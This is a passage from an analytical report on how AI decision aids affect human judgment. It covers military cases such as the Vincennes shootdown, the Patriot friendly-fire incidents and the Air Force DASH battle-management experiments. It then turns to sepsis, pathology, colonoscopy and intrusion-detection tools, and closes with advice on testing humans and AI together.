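An airline crew's assistant may lack information, but a military one also faces an enemy trying to feed it false information, so its accuracy in tests is a poor guide to its accuracy in the next battle. Suppose software that recognises targets is right 95% of the time in trials. If the enemy builds decoys that the software classifies correctly only 40% of the time, and a fifth of the objects it sees are decoys, its overall accuracy falls to 84%. The enemy will also put the decoys where mistakes do the most harm. The software's confidence score may not expose them, because a good decoy looks like a typical target.

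Deception can also corrupt the context an AI gives officers. But officers who can see the source of each fact may notice that a radar track and a scout's report disagree. A recommendation that merges the two hides the disagreement, and a machine in control acts on the merged information.

Military data are often incomplete too. Friendly aircraft identify themselves by answering a coded radio query from a system called identification friend or foe. An aircraft that doesn't answer may be an enemy, or it may have a broken transponder or the wrong code. A context display can show "no reply" without classifying the aircraft. A system that recommends an action has to count the missing reply for or against the aircraft, and an automatic weapon needs a rule for handling it.

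Short warning times, however, favour letting the system take control. A missile flying at 700 metres a second covers 30 kilometres in 43 seconds, and an interceptor needs part of that time to reach it. The crew may have time to approve a launch but not to compare options, and against a dozen missiles they may not have time even to approve each launch. The same argument supports automatic ground-collision avoidance, but a pilot can usually recover from a needless pull-up, while a crew cannot recall most missiles.

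Unlike a diversion, an attack carries legal duties that require people to distinguish military targets from civilians, weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, and take feasible precautions. US policy requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Software can estimate how many people live near a target, but recommending a strike also means judging whether the target is worth their lives, and the commander is responsible for that judgment.

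### The *Vincennes* and the displays that followed

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military jets also used. The cruiser's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter coming in to attack. They shot it down about seven minutes after take-off, killing all 290 people on board.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) say in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. The Navy's investigation supports a narrower account. Aegis recorded the aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian transponder code, but crew members reported that it was descending. One operator also read a military code, probably from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas.

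The displays showed the facts, but the crew had to work out what they meant. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, so somebody had to read it as a number on a smaller display, remember it, and compare it with a later reading to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. Analysts have since suggested that the track numbers could also have misled the crew, because the system had given the airliner's original number to a different aircraft that really was descending.

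Fourteen months earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, and the ship had not fired in its own defence. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris trace the Navy's research programme on Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) to both incidents. A display that only made crews quicker to shoot might have protected the *Stark*, but it would not have prevented the shooting down of Flight 655.

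Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) report in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* that existing systems served even experienced officers poorly in the programme's baseline tests. Their prototype plotted each contact's altitude against its distance from the ship and showed its past path, so officers could quickly see a climb or a dive. Another panel set out the evidence for and against the contact being a threat, and the assumptions each interpretation required. A further panel listed the steps the ship's orders called for, such as a radio warning, and when each was due. That list comes close to a recommendation, though the steps came from orders officers had settled before the emergency.

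The researchers tested the prototype with pairs of experienced officers, one acting as the ship's captain and the other as the tactical action officer, who advises the captain and directs the fight. The pairs defended a simulated ship near a crowded coast, where many contacts were ambiguous, with and without the prototype. When they used it, they needed fewer messages to clarify the situation, identified more of the critical contacts early, and took more defensive actions against imminent threats.

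More defensive action is an improvement if the danger is another *Stark*. Defensive actions include warnings as well as shots, so an increase doesn't necessarily mean that crews fired too readily. But the most important measure for avoiding another Flight 655 is how often crews fired on harmless aircraft, and an increase in defensive actions doesn't show that. The study was also small, and its officers faced simulated threats.

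### Patriot crews and automatic engagement

Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, automated more of the decision. Its software classified each radar track, selected which to engage, and could fire by itself, while the crew supervised and could intervene. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft.

The first was a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait on 23 March. The software classified it as a radar-homing missile, and the aircraft did not answer the identification query. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. The crew had no link to the wider picture of the air campaign, and British investigators found that their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms.

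On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the software had reported a ballistic missile. By later accounts, an officer had ordered the launchers made ready, and because the system was in automatic mode, it fired as soon as they were, without an order to fire. Earlier, an American F-16 had attacked a Patriot radar that was tracking it, but nobody was hurt.

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. The task force noted that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The procedure suited a heavy missile attack, but in this war Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

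Those proportions make even a very accurate classifier dangerous. Suppose the batteries' radars observed friendly aircraft two million times and the software misclassified one in a million of those observations as a missile. That would produce two false missile reports. If the software also detected all nine real missiles, two of its 11 missile reports, or 18%, would be friendly aircraft. A crew who knew only that the software was right about friendly aircraft 99.9999% of the time would not know that nearly one in five missile reports was false.

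The task force wanted operators to be more involved and have more control, supported by new software, displays and training. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, doubted that a person who only watches can step in effectively. The crew in Kuwait had a say, but the system showed them a label with no sign of uncertainty, and they had a minute to decide and almost nothing to check the label against.

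### When a description works as an order

Both Patriot crews received what looks like status information, the label "anti-radiation missile" with no recommended action. Their rules already specified how to respond to such a missile, so the label determined the response.

American aircrews use code words that distinguish identifying a contact from having permission to fire on it. A "bogey" is a contact whose identity is unknown. A "bandit" is a confirmed enemy, but the word does not by itself permit an attack. A "hostile" is an enemy that the crew may fire on under the rules of engagement. When software changes a label on a pilot's screen from "bogey" to "hostile", it both updates the description of the contact and signals that the pilot may fire.

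The earlier test for the three airports was whether the crew could tell which one the machine rated best. For weapons, a designer can ask whether the machine's label for a contact would trigger a rule that permits force. If it would, the machine is doing more than providing context. Showing a contact in red can have the same effect, because military maps use red for hostile contacts.

A display could instead show what the sensors found: "Five aircraft, 40 miles, heading towards you, no reply to two queries." The officer with the authority to declare the aircraft hostile would then decide whether to do so. This is slower, and she has to reach a conclusion that the software might reach more reliably. But it keeps the observation separate from the inference, so if another officer knows that a friendly flight has lost its transponders, the two can see which part of the case for calling the aircraft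 hostile no longer holds.

Developers are moving towards automating the inference of hostile intent. Aerospace America reports that in 2025 a Space Force laboratory in Colorado added work on automated assessment of hostility and intent, with functions for risk, intent and utility that help recommend responses to a human. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is also looking for AI to reduce confusion in missile defence. Sensors can measure a satellite's change of orbit, but any judgement about whether its owner intends an attack is a guess, and presenting it as a number labelled "intent" can make it look like another measurement.

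### AI that writes plans for battle managers

Air battle managers are officers who direct aircraft and match weapons to targets, usually from a radar screen. In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments, each called a Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), in which companies built software to help these officers. The software made recommendations by ranking actions, choosing weapons, or drawing up whole plans, which the military calls courses of action.

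| Experiment | What the software did | People alone | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Worked out which actions were possible against a contact | No figure released | Decisions about seven times as fast |
| DASH 2 | Matched weapons to targets | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
| DASH 3 | Drew up plans involving several services | About 19 minutes, 48% of plans usable | Under a minute, 97% usable for the best tool |

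In DASH 2, six companies and one military team had two weeks to build their tools. In the Air Force's own account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". Major General Robert Claude, who helped lead the experiments, was more guarded, saying in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Both statements could be true, since people also make unusable plans, but outsiders cannot judge the comparison without error rates for both the software and the people.

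In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gives the example of a faulty plan that chose an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud, which can hide the target from the weapon's sensor. A battle manager who checks the aircraft, range and fuel could easily approve such a plan. One tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, and Henley reports that a single adjustment to its algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%. That is encouraging for the developers, but a crew using the tool in combat would have had the unadjusted version.

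Checking the software's plans reduces its speed advantage. People took 320 seconds per plan and the software took 0.8, which is 400 times as fast. If an officer spends one minute checking each of the software's plans, the process is still about five times as fast as people working alone. But two of the companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems within an hour. An officer who tried to check all of one tool's solutions in an hour would have less than 0.6 seconds for each, so she would have to let software choose which ones she saw.

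DASH 3, in September 2025, had the most striking result. American, Canadian and British personnel worked on problems such as protecting a disabled ship, and Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives figures of 97% for the best tool and 48% for people. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately taken the participants outside their normal training, put them under stress, and given them about 20 pages of new material. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years of training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up all the data and reworked the written briefing so that its software could process it.

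The comparison is also between the best of several tools and typical human performance. A fair one would compare the average tool with the average team, or the best tool with the best team. The DASH 3 simulation also did not fully include weather, which caused the example error in DASH 2. Organisers instead introduced closed airfields and delays by hand. So the jump to 97% doesn't show that developers had fixed the kind of mistake Claude described.

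A commander most needs to know how good the final plans are when people work with the tool, and neither percentage measures that. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of its output as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. If officers fix the missing 20%, the team may do better than either figure, but officers who get used to plans that are nearly always right may stop checking for problems such as cloud. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

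In May 2026 the Air Force linked three software functions, which worked out what could be done about a target, ranked the weapons, and built plans around the best matches. Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking. With the tool, the team completed five or six, but by then it had also had a week's practice. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports that the first trends showed faster decisions, though the analysis was still under way. Neither account gives the share of plans that were usable.

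Chaining steps together makes that share more important. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, a chain of three steps that are each right 90% of the time is right 73% of the time. At 97% per step, it is right 91% of the time. The Air Force's model has 13 steps between information and an executable plan, which at 97% per step would be right 67% of the time. People could catch errors between steps, but each check uses up some of the time that the software saves.

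Ohlund wants the computers to give commanders a "menu of decisions". The commander makes the final choice, but only among plans that passed two earlier rankings. If the first program wrongly ruled out jamming a radar as impossible, every plan on the menu might involve bombing it. The display could list the kinds of action that the software ruled out and why.

### Starsage and the limits of a developer's claims

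In August 2025, fighter pilots tried an AI system in the role of battle manager. Fox News' *Fighter pilots take directions from AI in Pentagon’s groundbreaking test* reports that pilots of F-16s, F/A-18s and F-35s used Starsage, made by the company Raft, during a joint exercise. The pilots checked in by radio, and Starsage compared their reports with the day's orders and announced that enough aircraft were airborne for the mission.

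Pilots later asked Starsage to assess the threat. It replied with a "picture call", a short spoken description of the enemy's formation, and reported one heavy group of five aircraft ("heavy" means three or more). The sensor feed was simulated. A human battle manager monitored every scenario, and pilots could ask to speak to a human.

The exchanges that Fox describes consist mostly of context, although its headline is about taking directions. A picture call tells the pilot how many enemy aircraft there are and how they are arranged, and leaves the tactics to the pilot. Raft says that the system has also provided "tactical control" to live pilots in a simulation network. This goes further, because a controller tells pilots where to fly. The system can switch from describing the situation to giving directions within a sentence, and a pilot who has come to rely on the description may have little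 reason to question the heading that follows it.

Raft's chief executive, Shubhi Mishra, told Fox that Starsage improves accuracy and cuts decision time from minutes to seconds. Raft also claims "near-perfect accuracy" in tracking live aircraft missions. Both claims may be true, but they come from the seller, without an error rate, a count of trials or a comparison with human battle managers. Semafor's *US fighter pilots try taking directions from AI for the first time* (2025) relays the Fox report, so it doesn't independently confirm the claims. The flights do show that pilots could hold such an exchange with software while flying. Because the feed was simulated, they can't show how the system would handle jamming or decoys.

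Mishra also said the technology would have prevented the collision between an airliner and an Army helicopter near Washington in January 2025. According to Fox, investigators found that the helicopter's pilots did not hear part of an instruction because another transmission blocked it. An assistant that spoke over the same radio could also be blocked.

She argued that one human manager has to serve several pilots, whereas each pilot could have their own Starsage agent. Pilots would then no longer have to wait. But the human manager also keeps the pilots' pictures of the situation consistent and stops two of them from chasing the same target. Separate agents would have to coordinate this among themselves, and a trial would have to test whether they can when each aircraft receives a slightly different feed.

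Claims from combat need the same caution. Seck (2026) reports in *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* that Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force Special Operations Command, credited an AI tool with saving many aircraft in Operation Epic Fury. A commander is well placed to see that a tool was useful, but to say how many aircraft it saved, he would need to know how many the enemy would have hit without it.

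### How well future officers judge advice

Few independent studies have tested military users. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side, judging by the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

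In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. Those rounds include many in which the AI was right. In only the rounds where the AI was wrong, the estimates are about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for age, practice scores and other differences.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training may explain the gap, but say they can't prove it. Another explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right and the public got 52%, when guessing would score about 50%. A person who is guessing has good reason to take advice, even from an AI of unknown quality. Adjusting for practice scores should remove some of this difference, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The public also took the survey in 2022, before chatbots were widespread, while the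 cadets took it in 2025.

The cadets' attention to how well the adviser had been tested is better evidence of good judgment. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when told that it had been tested extensively and in 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. The public hardly distinguished between the two.

By the researchers' count, both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, so the training that may protect cadets from bad advice did not make them readier to take good advice. The 45% is probably too high, because it appears to be a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the person's first answer already matched the advice, so there was nothing to change. Underreliance does occur in the military, however. The War Zone recounts that a fighter pilot in an earlier test switched off an AI tool because he was convinced it would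 endanger him.

The study also tested only errors that people make by following advice. It could not detect cases where an officer misses an attack because no alarm sounded. Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) addressed this problem in *Eyes on the Mission* with an aid that doesn't recommend an action. Their 25 participants, mostly students with military training, each commanded a simulated mission in which three drones scanned a convoy's route for missiles. An eye tracker followed their gaze across the main map. If a drone was destroyed or the convoy entered a danger zone, and the commander didn't look at the relevant area within three seconds, the display added a message or a flashing red box.

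Commanders scored significantly better with the aid (p = 0.013) on a scale that combined the convoy's survival, the time taken and the reporting of late strikes. But the gain appeared only among those who first did the mission without the aid. Those who started with the aid did about equally well both times.

Practice could explain this pattern even if the aid helps. If the aid and a first attempt each add ten points, people who get the aid second gain 20 points, while people who get it first gain ten from practice but lose ten when the aid is removed, so their scores stay level. With so few people, the result also fits other explanations, such as an aid that helps only once someone knows the task. The aid did not significantly change how quickly commanders made their first decision after an interruption. It is also hard to say how the cues helped, because 88% of participants said they hadn't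 noticed them.

An enemy can also use an attention aid to mislead the commander. If the screen always flashes when a drone is lost, the enemy can shoot one down to draw the commander's attention away from the real attack. Testing the aid against someone who knows how it works would show how serious this risk is.

### Fast recommendations and nominal approval

Speed matters in military command because the enemy is also making decisions. A mobile missile launcher may fire and drive away within minutes, and a plan to strike it is useless once it has gone. If the launcher is aimed at a city, a slow decision can also lead to civilian deaths. In such cases, AI recommendations that are right 90% of the time may do less harm than careful judgments that come too late.

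AI has already changed the scale of targeting. The Maven Smart System combines sensor data and helps identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that an American corps using it matched, with 20 people, the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, US commanders reportedly used Maven to get information in minutes instead of hours or days, and to attack thousands of targets in a short time.

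The objection is that a person can approve a strike without judging it, and their signature wouldn't show this. Suppose ten officers split 1,000 proposed targets over a 12-hour shift. They have about seven minutes for each target. That may be enough to confirm that the target is a radar, but it probably isn't enough to find out whether a family has moved into the building next door, if nobody has put that on the screen.

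Israel's use of the Lavender system in Gaza drew public attention to this argument. Early reports said that officers had only seconds to approve each suspected fighter it identified. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, the important judgment came before officers reviewed any individual case, when commanders chose that level. If the confidence figure is well calibrated, a commander who accepts 90% confidence for 1,000 people accepts about 100 mistaken identities.

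An officer may also defer to a machine because she is following orders. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standard procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior people who wrote them. Nearly 60 countries have endorsed a declaration that calls for training against automation bias, but training helps little if the procedure leaves personnel no time to apply it.

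An officer's approval is a judgment only if she could reasonably have refused. To refuse, she needs time, some evidence that doesn't come from the system making the recommendation, and the authority to say no without proving the machine wrong. Records can show whether she uses them. If a team approves 1,000 recommendations in a row from software known to be wrong one time in ten, it is not catching the errors.

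Designers can also automate flying while leaving weapons to people. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has worked with the Air Force on modified F-16s whose pilots can switch between human and AI control. In a separate test, an uncrewed jet fired an air-to-air missile at a digital target. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* emphasises that humans kept oversight of weapon release. The protection this oversight offers depends on what the human sees before release. A pilot who sees only a red symbol marked "hostile" and a request to fire is in much the same position as the Patriot crew in Kuwait.

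Many targets also don't require a fast decision. A planner considering a strike on a bridge has time to study the evidence, ask who uses it and wait for a school bus to cross. An incoming missile leaves no time for this, but a commander can prepare by deciding in advance where, when and against what the system may fire automatically. On the night the F/A-18 was shot down, those limits could have restricted automatic fire along the routes friendly aircraft were taking home.

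## Applying the choice in medicine and computer security

A doctor who is unsure of a diagnosis can order another test, which a crew facing a missile cannot do. Software can help the doctor choose that test instead of making the diagnosis. One research team compared these two uses of AI in diagnosing sepsis.

### Sepsis: a risk score or the next test

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's abnormal response to an infection. It affects about 49 million people a year and can kill within hours of the first symptoms. The standard test, a blood culture, takes at least eight hours, so doctors usually have to start treatment before they have the result.

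Many US hospitals use a module from Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, that calculates a risk score from the patient's record and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023, a different team from the one that tested the diversion assistant) reports interviews with five doctors and a nurse at one hospital who had used the module. All six had come to ignore it.

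They complained most about the alarm's timing. The score depends on data in the record, which contains little when a patient first arrives. One emergency doctor said that relying on the alarm would put her three or four hours behind. It often went off just after a doctor had diagnosed sepsis and begun ordering antibiotics, and staff then had to record that treatment had already started. They could silence the alarm only temporarily.

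False alarms made this worse. The same doctor said that emergency doctors already face more than 20 interruptions an hour, so inaccurate alarms become background noise. The module listed how much each factor contributed to a score, but only one of the six knew this. A high score also came with no recommended next step, and one clinician doubted that a score of 90% would lead to a different decision than a score of 10%.

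The researchers then built a prototype called SepsisLab. It forecasts the risk over the next four hours, draws a band around the forecast to show the uncertainty, and lists the five missing laboratory tests that would narrow the band most. A doctor can select a test and see its expected effect before ordering it.

To estimate the uncertainty, the software repeatedly fills in the missing results with plausible values and recalculates the risk. If the recalculated risks vary widely, the forecast is uncertain. For each missing test, the software then tries many possible results and averages the uncertainty that remains. In an invented case, the risk estimates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Knowing the patient's lactate, which often rises when tissues lack oxygen, would reduce this to 12 points on average. Knowing the white blood cell count would reduce it only to 17, so the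 software would put lactate first.

The researchers tested the method on old hospital records. Without any laboratory results, the model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it 79% of the time. This rose to 89% with the 9.6% of results that the software selected, and to 90% with all of them.

Advice to order a lactate test is still a recommendation under this report's definitions, but it comes before a diagnosis. A needless blood test usually does little harm, and a useful one can change the treatment. By the break-even rule, the software could therefore recommend needless tests fairly often and still help.

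However, the software ranks tests by how much they reduce the model's uncertainty about sepsis, which may not be what the doctor needs. If the risk is somewhere between 70% and 90% and she would give antibiotics at either end, a test that narrows the range won't change her decision, and waiting for it could delay treatment. The patient may also have a blood clot in the lung, which the suggested tests might not reveal, so a doctor who works down the list could keep refining her estimate of the sepsis risk and miss the clot.

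The same six clinicians each tried SepsisLab for about half an hour, and all of them liked the forecast and the suggested tests. Two said it made them feel less like they were competing with the AI. One of these two said that if the model needed certain tests, "you got it, buddy, I will order those labs". The researchers present this as a sign of collaboration, but ordering every test the software suggests may also be overreliance. Others worried about the model's reliability or about seeing too much information at once.

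The clinicians were judging a design that was based on their own complaints, and the researchers did not measure whether it made diagnoses faster or more accurate. SepsisLab also kept a risk score, so some of its appeal may have come from the earlier forecast rather than the suggested tests. Still, clinicians who ignored software that offered a diagnosis were willing to consider SepsisLab's advice about what to find out next.

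### Pathology: showing where to look

A pathologist looking for cancer may have to search a huge image of tissue for a tiny tumour. Zhang and colleagues, who ran the diversion experiment, describe a system by Lindvall and colleagues that takes her to suspicious regions. The system doesn't show whether its model classified a region as a tumour or how confident it was, so she has to judge the tissue herself.

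She can save time only if she can safely skip the other regions. Lindvall and colleagues therefore set the threshold for marking a region to favour sensitivity, the share of real tumours that the software marks, over accuracy. An invented example shows why. Suppose a set of images contains 10,000 regions, 20 of them with a tumour:

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour regions marked | 16 | 19 |
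| Tumour regions missed | 4 | 1 |
| Healthy regions marked | 20 | 400 |
| Regions to inspect | 36 | 419 |
| Accuracy | 99.8% | 96.0% |

The strict threshold is more accurate because healthy regions vastly outnumber tumours, but it misses four tumours. The loose threshold gives the pathologist 383 more regions to inspect. At five seconds per region, she would spend an extra 32 minutes and find three more tumours. Inspecting all 10,000 regions at that speed would take almost 14 hours.

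A false mark takes up a few seconds of her time and, unlike a false sepsis alarm, requires no written reply. But about 95% of the marks in this example are on healthy tissue, and after a few hundred of them she may start dismissing marks too quickly.

Hiding the model's confidence stops it from influencing a pathologist's judgment, but it also withholds information that can help her. Pilots in the second icing experiment stalled less often when they could see how confident their aid was. Hiding confidence makes the most sense when the pathologist can judge a region much better than the software, and less sense when the tissue is ambiguous.

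The software also rules out every region it leaves unmarked, a decision she never sees. As with the traffic at Hanover, nothing on the screen prompts her to think of a tumour there. Checking a random sample of unmarked regions would reveal little, because only one in 9,581 contains a tumour. A laboratory would learn more by testing the software on images with known tumours, including rare kinds.

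### Computer security: selecting the evidence

Security analysts sort through alerts to find the real attacks. They often have plenty of data about each alert but struggle to know which data to look at. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that selects the data for them. The assistant then shows how strongly each item counts for or against each type of intrusion, without recommending which type to choose, in line with Miller's evaluative AI.

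The researchers meant ContextBuddy to learn from analysts' past investigations, but such records are scarce, so they trained it to imitate the information requests of programs that classify intrusions. They had trained these programs by rewarding correct, confident answers and penalising repeated requests for the same information. When the researchers paired ContextBuddy with the programs on new alerts, it improved their results overall, although in about 15 cases a program abandoned a correct answer after using ContextBuddy's suggestions.

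Thirteen people then tried the assistant. Ten had technical knowledge of networks, but only one had used an intrusion detection system. Each classified four alerts with all the available information, four with only ContextBuddy's selection, and four with a selection they could change.

| | All information | Fixed selection | Adjustable selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 65.4% | 86.5% | 65.4% |
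| Average time per alert | 187 seconds | 142 seconds | 183 seconds |
| Trust in the explanations | 5.23 | 4.95 | 4.94 |

With the fixed selection, accuracy rose by 21 percentage points (p = 0.008) and people took 24% less time (p = 0.014). They were also more accurate than ContextBuddy alone, which classified 75% of the alerts correctly. Their trust in the explanations did not increase, which is another reason not to use trust as a measure of success.

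The improvement was 11 more correct answers out of 52. Seven of the 11 came from one kind of alert, harmless activity that the model tended to misclassify as an attack. Nobody classified these alerts correctly with all the information or with the adjustable selection. Each person saw only one such alert per condition, so the result may depend heavily on which alerts the researchers chose.

Surprisingly, people lost the whole benefit when they could add information. Participants said they treated the full and selected views as two versions of the assistant and weren't sure which to follow when the two disagreed. Everyone did this condition last, so tiredness may also have contributed. A professional analyst might know which extra data would settle the matter, but the study can't show this.

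The experiment also doesn't show whether evidence works better than a recommendation, because no condition explicitly recommended a type of intrusion. However, the display summarised the evidence for each type, so users could probably tell which one the model favoured, and that counts as a recommendation by the test used for the three airports. The experiment gives stronger support to the simpler idea that beginners do better with a few relevant facts than with all of them.

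### What happens to a doctor's skill

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and AI can mark possible polyps on the live video. As with the pathology system, the software shows her where to look, and she makes every diagnosis. Even so, doctors may become worse at searching when the software is off, because it takes over part of the search when it is on.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then had it on for some days and off for others. They compared procedures done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

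Before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, when working without it, they found one in 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If AI exposure caused the whole drop, doctors working without AI would find adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000 than before.

When the software was on, the rate was 25.3%. A trial comparing days with and without AI over the same months would therefore show a gain of about three points from using it. But 25.3% was also lower than the 28.4% doctors achieved before they had any AI, although that difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit reported in earlier randomized trials may have come from doctors doing worse on the cases without AI.

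The study was observational, so anything else that changed when the AI arrived could explain the drop. For example, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argues that the extra work could have tired or hurried the doctors. He also doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead.

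The drop was also uneven. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could easily be chance. Rates fell most at the centres where they had started highest, which can happen when an unusually good period is followed by an ordinary one. The overall drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, which might have shown whether the doctors had become less careful.

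A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers had removed it. They counted the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
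|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it. Their rate stayed somewhat higher afterwards, but the gain almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctors had performed the procedures. This fits the earlier nutrition experiments, in which people made better decisions with AI recommendations but did not learn from them. The experienced doctors' rate did not change significantly.

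The two studies may both be right, because the Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the software is gone, which would also fit Osmani's idea of a change in habits. If so, a hospital would face the greatest risk when AI software it uses on most days suddenly fails.

The Norwegian trial could also have missed a loss of skill. It didn't count polyps under 5 mm, and the less experienced doctors had over a year of extra practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a decline. Among experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall of up to 24% in the odds of finding a polyp. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

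### How this work differs from flying

Pilots rarely divert flights, but a doctor may perform hundreds of colonoscopies a year. That gives a hospital enough similar cases to measure how well each doctor performs with and without AI, and to notice if her unaided results get worse. An airline can do this for diversions only in a simulator. Repetition also makes minor annoyances matter more, because a false alarm that a pilot would tolerate once in a career may interrupt a nurse several times a shift.

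People in these jobs also often have more time. A pathologist can return to a difficult image the next day or show it to a colleague, so she has time to weigh evidence for several diagnoses. Participants in the ContextBuddy study took two or three minutes per alert. But a colonoscopy is more like flying, because the doctor has to notice a polyp while it is on the screen.

Feedback is slower in medicine and computer security than in aviation. A flight crew that diverts to a crowded airport will discover the problem within the hour, while a doctor who misses an adenoma may not learn of it for years, if ever. An analyst who dismisses a real intrusion may never hear of it again, and a patient's recovery on antibiotics doesn't confirm a diagnosis of sepsis, because the patient may never have had it. Doctors and analysts can't learn from everyday experience when to trust the software, so their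 employers have to check a share of the cases independently and tell them the results.

Users also vary more in expertise and responsibility than airline pilots do. Nurses receive the sepsis alarm and decide whether to involve a doctor, who then decides on treatment. Zhang, Yu and colleagues point out that most systems show nurses and doctors the same screen, although a nurse may need to know how urgently to call the doctor, while the doctor needs to know which test to order.

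In colonoscopy, Pedersen and colleagues favour giving the software mainly to trainees and early-career doctors, because they were the ones who found more polyps with it. These doctors also most need to learn to search for themselves, so a hospital that follows this advice should schedule regular sessions for them with the software switched off.

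## Testing the human and the AI together before use

An airline has too few diversions to learn from everyday use of a diversion assistant, and a military unit may first use its assistant in a battle. Both have to find out beforehand how people perform with the software. Testing the software alone isn't enough, because people may catch far more of its mistakes with one display than with another, as they did in the experiment with unmanned vehicles.

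### Planning the test

A test is most useful when it settles a choice the designer faces, such as whether to add a recommendation to a table of airports. Before the test, the team should write down which measure it will use to decide and what result would count against the recommendation. A team that waits until it has seen the data to do this can usually find something that favours its design. With 12 independent measures and the usual 5% threshold, there is a 46% chance that at least one will differ significantly between two equally good versions.

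The participants should be people who do the job. Students and members of the public are easier to recruit, but they can't show how professionals use knowledge the machine lacks to catch mistakes. For example, someone who has never flown to a crowded alternate airport has little reason to think about traffic there. The group should include both recently qualified staff and veterans, but nobody who helped design the software. If two pilots will use the assistant together, they should test it in pairs.

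The test needs a version without AI, in which crews use what they otherwise would, such as charts and a paper checklist. It also needs a version that gives context but no recommendation. Otherwise, if crews do better with the full assistant than with charts, nobody can tell whether the recommendation helped or the context alone was enough. The team should assign people to versions at random. If everyone tries every version, the team should vary the order so that practice doesn't favour whichever comes last.

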